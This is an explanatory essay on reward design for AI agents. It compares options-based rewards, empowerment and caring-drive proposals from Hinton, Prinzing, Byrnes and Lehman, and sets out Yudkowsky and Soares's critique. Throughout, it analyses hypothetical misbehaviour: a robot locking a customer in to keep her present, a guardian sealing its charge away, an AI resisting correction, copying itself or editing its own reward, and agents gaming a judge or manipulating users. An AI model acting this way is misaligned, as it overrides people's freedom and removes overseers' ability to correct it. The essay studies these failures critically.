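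The results were better in larger tests. In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a partner that moved at random, the leader's choice averaged 19.1 per cent of the maximum and its reward 4.0 per cent. With a cooperative partner, the figures were 55.3 and 94.3 per cent. A helper trained only to increase the leader's choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. But Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, and a robot can't read a person's policy.

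They also tested a helper that shared out three kinds of goods between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of the three. The consumers failed to get what they wanted in 33.6 per cent of attempts when the helper acted at random, 8.1 per cent when the helper trained on their actual preferences, and between 7.1 and 8.2 per cent when it trained on their choices. All these tests used simulated agents, and none of the leaders tried to get away from its helper.

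Whether such a reward protects a departing customer depends on when the robot stops counting her options. Suppose she has four options while she waits in the unlocked shop, three if the door is locked, eight after she leaves with the part, and four if she leaves without it. At each step, the robot earns the entropy of these options, treating them as equally likely. It also earns 10 for the job. As before, γ is 0.9 and she walks out of an unlocked shop with probability 0.2 per step.

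| What the robot does | Counts her options only in the shop | Counts them wherever she is |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the part | 10 | 40 |
| Stalls with the door open | 7.1 | 20 |
| Stalls with the door locked | 15.8 | 15.8 |

If the robot stops counting her options when she leaves, it is again being rewarded for her presence, and it gets the most reward by locking her in with three options. If it keeps counting after she leaves, it gets the most reward by serving her and the least by locking the door. But to keep counting, it needs a model of what she can do in places it can't see. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' door and corridor tests, the helper could always observe the leader's position.

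The measure that looks one step ahead also has the weakness that it counts indecision as freedom. If there is a 99 per cent chance that Anna will go out, her next move carries only 0.08 bits. If the robot can make her hesitate until she is equally likely to stay or go, the figure rises to 1 bit. The robot could then increase its reward by asking "You're leaving already?", although its designers meant that reward to protect her freedom. Counting the states she could reach avoids this, since she can go or stay in both cases.

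A related measure, empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. It depends on what the person could do rather than what they are likely to do. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested an earlier helper by Du and colleagues that used an approximation of empowerment. The helper opened the door when it looked two to five steps ahead and left the corridor clear when it looked one or two steps ahead, so it passed both tests only when it looked two steps ahead.

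More recent proposals try to measure people's power over longer periods. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) would reward an AI system for people's ability to bring about whatever they might come to want. The method doesn't require learning their current goals, which change and are hard to identify, but it assumes that the system has a good model of the world.

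*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises plain empowerment for ignoring the limits of people's reasoning, whether they attain their goals, and how to combine the interests of several people. Its own measure can include what people know about the system's actions, which would matter if the robot locked the front door and left the back door open without telling Anna. Conflicts between people, the subject of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), are harder to resolve. For example, if the robot holds the lift for Anna, Ben has to wait.

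*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It describes a writing and coding assistant that learns to complete only the predictable part of a text, then stop and leave the next decision to the person. Each training example uses the longest continuation whose probability, which another model estimates, stays above a threshold. This gives people control over their work, but that is different from making it easy for them to end a conversation.

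The main objection to all these rewards is that having more options does not always make people better off. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a theoretical result that, for most possible goals, an optimal agent prefers states that keep more options open. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee anything about a particular agent, and the leader that wanted the apple in the dead end was an exception. People can also have good reasons to give up options. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may want an assistant to keep betting sites blocked, but rewarding the assistant for the number of sites the person can visit would encourage it to unblock them.

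Short-term satisfaction isn't a reliable substitute. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for it may undermine people's long-term power to act. However, a reward for keeping people's options open ignores satisfaction. A robot trained on it might leave the front door unlocked for Anna, but it would have no reason to prefer that she enjoy her evening if a miserable one left her just as free.

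## Rewarding care for people instead of their presence

A friend who cared about Anna would want her evening to go well, wherever she spent it. Several researchers have proposed building agents with this kind of concern. In attachment theory's terms, such an agent would have the caregiver's role, whereas an agent rewarded for people's presence has the infant's. Most of the proposals are arguments or sketches, supported by a few simulations.

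### A guardian rewarded for survival

*Recreating the caring drive*, a forum post, starts from animals that look after their young. A mother has to recognise her baby, keep track of it, protect it from its own mistakes and work out what it needs without access to its thoughts. Evolution favoured whatever spread her genes, but it produced an animal that wants good things to happen to her baby. The post suggests looking for training conditions that produce a similar drive in artificial agents:

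1. An agent earns reward for its own survival in a simulated world.
2. A weaker agent, the "baby", appears beside it. From then on the first agent, the "mother", earns reward only for how long the baby survives.
3. The baby gradually becomes more capable.
4. If the mother seems to care for the baby, researchers look inside her network for the mechanism, then try to rebuild it and direct it at people.

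The post reports no experiment and states that it has no concrete design. It also calls survival time a proxy and warns that a very capable mother might collect the reward by keeping the baby alive in something like cryosleep.

A reward of 1 for every step the baby is alive has the same form as a presence reward, with h now meaning "the baby is alive". Suppose a baby that moves freely dies with probability d at each step, while a baby sealed in a box never dies. The mother's return is 1/(1 − γ + γd) if she leaves the baby free and 1/(1 − γ) if she seals it in. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, these are about 50 and 100, so she would give up as much as about 50 in reward to seal the baby in.

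A designer could add a bonus g for every step the baby spends free. The guardian then leaves the baby free only if g exceeds γd/(1 − γ), which is 0.99 here, so a free step has to be worth about twice as much as a sealed one. At γ = 0.999 the bonus has to be about 10, so this reward makes a more far-sighted guardian more overprotective.

### Maternal instincts and love

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that capable agents will try to stay alive and gain control, and that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. At a later talk in Toronto, he said that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves, and wrote on a slide that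 they should want people to be happy and to realise their potential (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

Hinton has not specified a reward or training method for his proposal. He says in Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that he doesn't know how to do it technically. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* still described the proposal as theoretical.

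Some critics dispute the analogy. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many mothers don't bond with their babies immediately and that the bond often develops over time. This is an objection to the idea of an instinct that works from birth, but much less of an objection to care that an agent learns, as in Balogh's simulation, where a "child" network learned from a "mother" before acting alone. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told the same Las Vegas conference that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her point matters for anyone who wants to leave, because a good mother stops her baby from crawling out of the front door, and the analogy doesn't show when an AI should stop treating an adult that way.

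In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing proposes giving an AI the final goal of loving humanity. He wants to avoid what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiations, which satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. For example, an AI told to maximise happiness might put electrodes in people's brains. Prinzing hopes that an AI with the goal of love would understand love better as it became more intelligent, and act on that understanding.

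The love Prinzing has in mind includes the trust and respect found between friends, and compassion for people in need. It excludes romantic love and attachment, which he describes as affection for a particular individual. The AI would love everyone equally. It might step back to let someone struggle and learn, as a father does with his daughter. Prinzing suspects that it would withdraw from two people who each demanded that it side against the other. A presence reward would penalise the AI for withdrawing.

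Prinzing's evidence is about what people mean by "love". In one set of studies, people found it "very contradictory" to say that someone loved a person without being invested in that person's well-being for its own sake. This supports his definition but doesn't show how to train an AI to fit it. He assumes that researchers have already learned how to give a machine such concepts, which is a large part of the difficulty. He also acknowledges that a religious zealot may sincerely believe that forced conversion is good for people, and he relies on a superintelligence to have better views about well-being.

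### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants a field devoted to designing reward functions. He complains that textbooks on reinforcement learning spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and hundreds of pages on how to maximise the reward. He studies how the brain produces social motives because people's innate rewards lead, at least sometimes, to compassion.

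Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and its effects. A penalty for lying is behaviourist. In practice it applies only when someone catches the lie, so training may teach the agent to avoid getting caught. The presence rewards in the robot experiments are all behaviourist. Other rewards depend on what is happening inside the agent. For example, the curiosity reward that drew the artificial fish to their tankmates was calculated from each fish's own predictions.

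He suggests that human sympathy works in this second way. In his account, the brain has simple built-in detectors for faces, voices and human touch. While these detect a real person, a second detector learns what it is like to have someone there. When nobody is there, the second detector stops learning but keeps responding to thoughts about people, so a friend's suffering can feel bad even from far away. If it kept learning while the friend was away, it would learn not to respond to suffering out of sight.

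Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's substitute for praise is also learned from times when the caregiver is present, but it scores the agent's situation and action. Byrnes's version would instead respond to the agent's thoughts about the person.

With this idea, the household robot's reward would depend on how well it believes Anna is doing. If it expects her to enjoy dinner with friends as much as an evening at home, it gains nothing by blocking the door. But it could also earn reward by believing that she is fine and never checking, much as people avoid bad news. And if it thinks the roads are dangerous, it again has a reason to keep her in. These consequences are inferences from the design, which nobody has built into a household robot.

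Byrnes doesn't claim to have a reward function that would work, and he accepts that there may not be one. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, and he says it needs much more experimental evidence. He also warns that an AI with a drive like this could feel compassion for other AIs but not for people. His programme concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, rather than today's language models.

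### Engagement and growth in a simulated person

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) takes love to mean supporting other people's growth in directions they choose. A machine could do this without having feelings or a relationship with the user. Lehman would rather have a social media feed help lonely people find each other than give them artificial companions.

The experiments use an 8-by-8 grid of cells. The agent on the grid represents a person, and the grid represents the technology around them. The person has five needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. Each need has a level from 0 to 100 that drops by 1 per step. Some cells restore a need by 7 times the cell's replenishment rate per step. Following a fixed rule, the person goes to the most attractive known cell for the lowest unmet need and stays until that need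 is full or a lower one reaches zero.

In the "adversarial" version, Lehman added belonging cells that were more attractive than the ordinary ones but restored belonging more slowly. An ordinary cell has a rate of 1, so belonging rises by 6 per step after decay and goes from zero to full in 17 steps. At a rate of 0.25, it rises by 0.75 per step and takes 133 steps. But hunger drops from full to zero in only 100 steps, so the person has to leave to eat before the need for belonging is met. Below a rate of one seventh, belonging falls even while the person stays.

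Lehman measured flourishing as the average number of needs met. In the adversarial version, flourishing was lower, while engagement, roughly the time spent on cells that serve a need, was higher.

A second experiment began with a supportive grid and let a search program change the number, attractiveness and replenishment rate of the extra belonging cells. When the program selected for flourishing, engagement rose too. When it selected for engagement, both measures rose at first, so a company watching the early results would have seen no conflict between engagement and its users' interests. Then the program found that many attractive cells with very low replenishment kept the person busiest, and flourishing fell.

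Real systems can't measure a person's flourishing directly, so Lehman next tried using a language model as a judge. He gave the model a log of the person's activities, such as "browsed social media for 280 minutes", and prompted it to judge from the viewpoint of a thoughtful friend whether the person was growing. It classified all 15 runs of each kind correctly. Lehman then optimised the grid for the probability that the model would answer yes. These grids met 3.60 needs on average, compared with 2.38 for grids optimised for engagement. According to the appendix, grids optimised directly for flourishing met only 3.40, which is odd because optimising for a proxy shouldn't work better than optimising for the quantity itself. The figures also conflict with a statement in the same appendix that the search using the judge couldn't reach the levels achieved by direct optimisation.

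The judge also made a mistake when Lehman simulated two kinds of heavy social media user, one addicted and the other part of a supportive creative community. From activity logs alone, it concluded that neither was flourishing. When the system could ask the users how they felt, it consistently told them apart.

Much of this follows from what Lehman built in. The person's needs, the rule they follow and the measure of flourishing all come from the same theory. Harmful cells appeared in the logs as social media and good ones as meeting friends, so the judge could rely on social media's reputation. Language models also played the users who answered the questions. In a further test, an app that told users about their romantic attachment style helped them flourish sooner, but the program was written to increase a user's "self-awareness" whenever the app guessed correctly.

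Lehman describes the results as intuitive given the assumptions, and says that a real measure of flourishing isn't available and would be unsafe to optimise without caution. The search program found the harmful cells by itself, which supports the claim that engagement is a risky target. But the person could never leave the grid, so the experiments don't show whether a system rewarded for flourishing would let people leave.

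### Whether trained care would be a distortion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that training can produce care that people would want. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, on the website for their book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet people care about things that correlated with reproduction in the past, and hardly at all about reproductive fitness itself. Similarly, they argue, an AI trained to love people would, at best, probably end up caring about correlates of love.

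During training, an agent that wants people to flourish might look the same as one that wants them intact, since both will pull a child out of the road. Once the agent is powerful enough to do things that never came up in training, the two goals can lead to very different actions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that freezes people, keeps them alive against their will, or stops them from having children and makes the last generation comfortable. Such an AI might understand exactly what people had meant by care without holding that value itself. Greater intelligence would then only make it better at pursuing its distorted version of care.

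Part of their case doesn't apply to Hinton's proposal. They argue that few species look after their parents, which counts against the hope that AI will treat people as its parents. But they also note that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, which is the relationship Hinton has in mind. The argument about correlates applies both to that hope and to Hinton's proposal.

Small simulations partly support that argument. In Balogh's simulation, a child network that learned care from reports of people's condition hid harm instead of preventing it. The agents that showed goal misgeneralisation pursued something correlated with the intended goal, even though their reward was correct. These cases show that distortion happens, but not how large it would be in a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say the actual outcome is impossible to predict, and their expectation that it will be even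 stranger than their examples is conjecture.

### What human parents show

One reply is that human parents love their children even though evolution's methods were crude. *Recreating the caring drive* adds that this love has survived enormous changes in how people live. Mothers in industrial cities kept caring for their babies without generations of new selection, and stray cats adapt their care to city streets.

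Parental love is evidence that a blind process can produce concern for someone else's welfare. It is also consistent with the objection, since it is a correlate of reproductive fitness that happens to be good for the child.

Evolution may have selected against protection that stopped children from growing up, because a parent who kept a child sealed in a box would have no grandchildren. A reward for how long the baby survives lacks this check. The forum post also suggests a chain in which agent 1 is rewarded for agent 2's survival and agent 2 for agent 3's. Agent 1 would still gain by sealing agent 2 in, because agent 3's survival adds nothing to agent 1's reward. Rewarding agent 1 for later generations, or for what agent 2 manages without help, would come closer to what evolution selected for. No experiment in the post tests this.

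Human parents are an imperfect guide in other ways. Evolution shaped them to abandon offspring when resources ran short, as the post concedes. Children also grow up to be as strong and clever as their parents, while Hinton's AI mothers would stay far more capable than the people they looked after. Experience with human families therefore can't show how care would change under a permanent gap in ability.

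### Whether understanding care is enough

Another reply is that language models have already learned what care means from human writing, so developers don't have to build the concept from scratch. Lehman's judge supports the claim that models understand care. So does a test in which a language model answered a questionnaire in the role of people with different attachment styles, and its answers matched the patterns found in human surveys.

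Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could understand care perfectly, so evidence that a model understands care doesn't rebut their argument. Lehman's optimisation experiment is more relevant because it used a model's understanding of care as the target, and the simulated person did better than when the target was engagement. Developers could use a similar model as a judge to supply an agent's reward.

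But the search was weak, with only 20 evaluations per run, and the probability the judge gave to "yes" soon passed 99.9 per cent. Beyond that point, its score could hardly distinguish a good life from a better one, or from a log that merely read well. An agent trained hard against Lehman's judge might learn to produce reassuring logs, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users for better ratings, although those ratings measured approval rather than welfare. The judge's mistake about the creative social media users suggests a milder distortion, in which an AI takes away something good for a particular person because it is bad for most people.

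### Whether people could correct it

Imperfect care might be good enough if people could notice its faults and fix them. Lehman recommends systems that keep asking users whether they are having the effect users want, and that let them opt out. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, which shows that a company can reverse a mistake when its product cannot resist.

A more capable agent might resist correction. Suppose a robot currently earns 1 per step from its drive to protect Anna, and its developers plan a correction. Judged by its present drive, the corrected robot would earn only 0.6 per step. If the robot can foresee this and cares only about its present drive, it would give up as much as 4 in reward at γ = 0.9, or 40 at γ = 0.99, to prevent the correction. This incentive has the same form as the incentive to block an exit.

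Hinton relies on this kind of resistance. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he argued in October 2026 that an AI able to rewrite its own code should not want to remove its caring drive. A mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This reluctance would protect a distorted caring drive just as much as a good one, so developers would have to get the drive right before the agent became able to defend it.

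Byrnes raises a related problem with learning from mistakes. Training corrects an agent's values only after it has acted, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or edited its own reward.

*Recreating the caring drive* proposes working with agents that can find new ways of protecting the baby but can't think of cryosleep. Researchers could take these agents apart, learn how the drive works and build a better one. This avoids the danger of correcting a powerful agent, but testing an agent that can't think of cryosleep won't show whether its drive would lead it to reject the idea.
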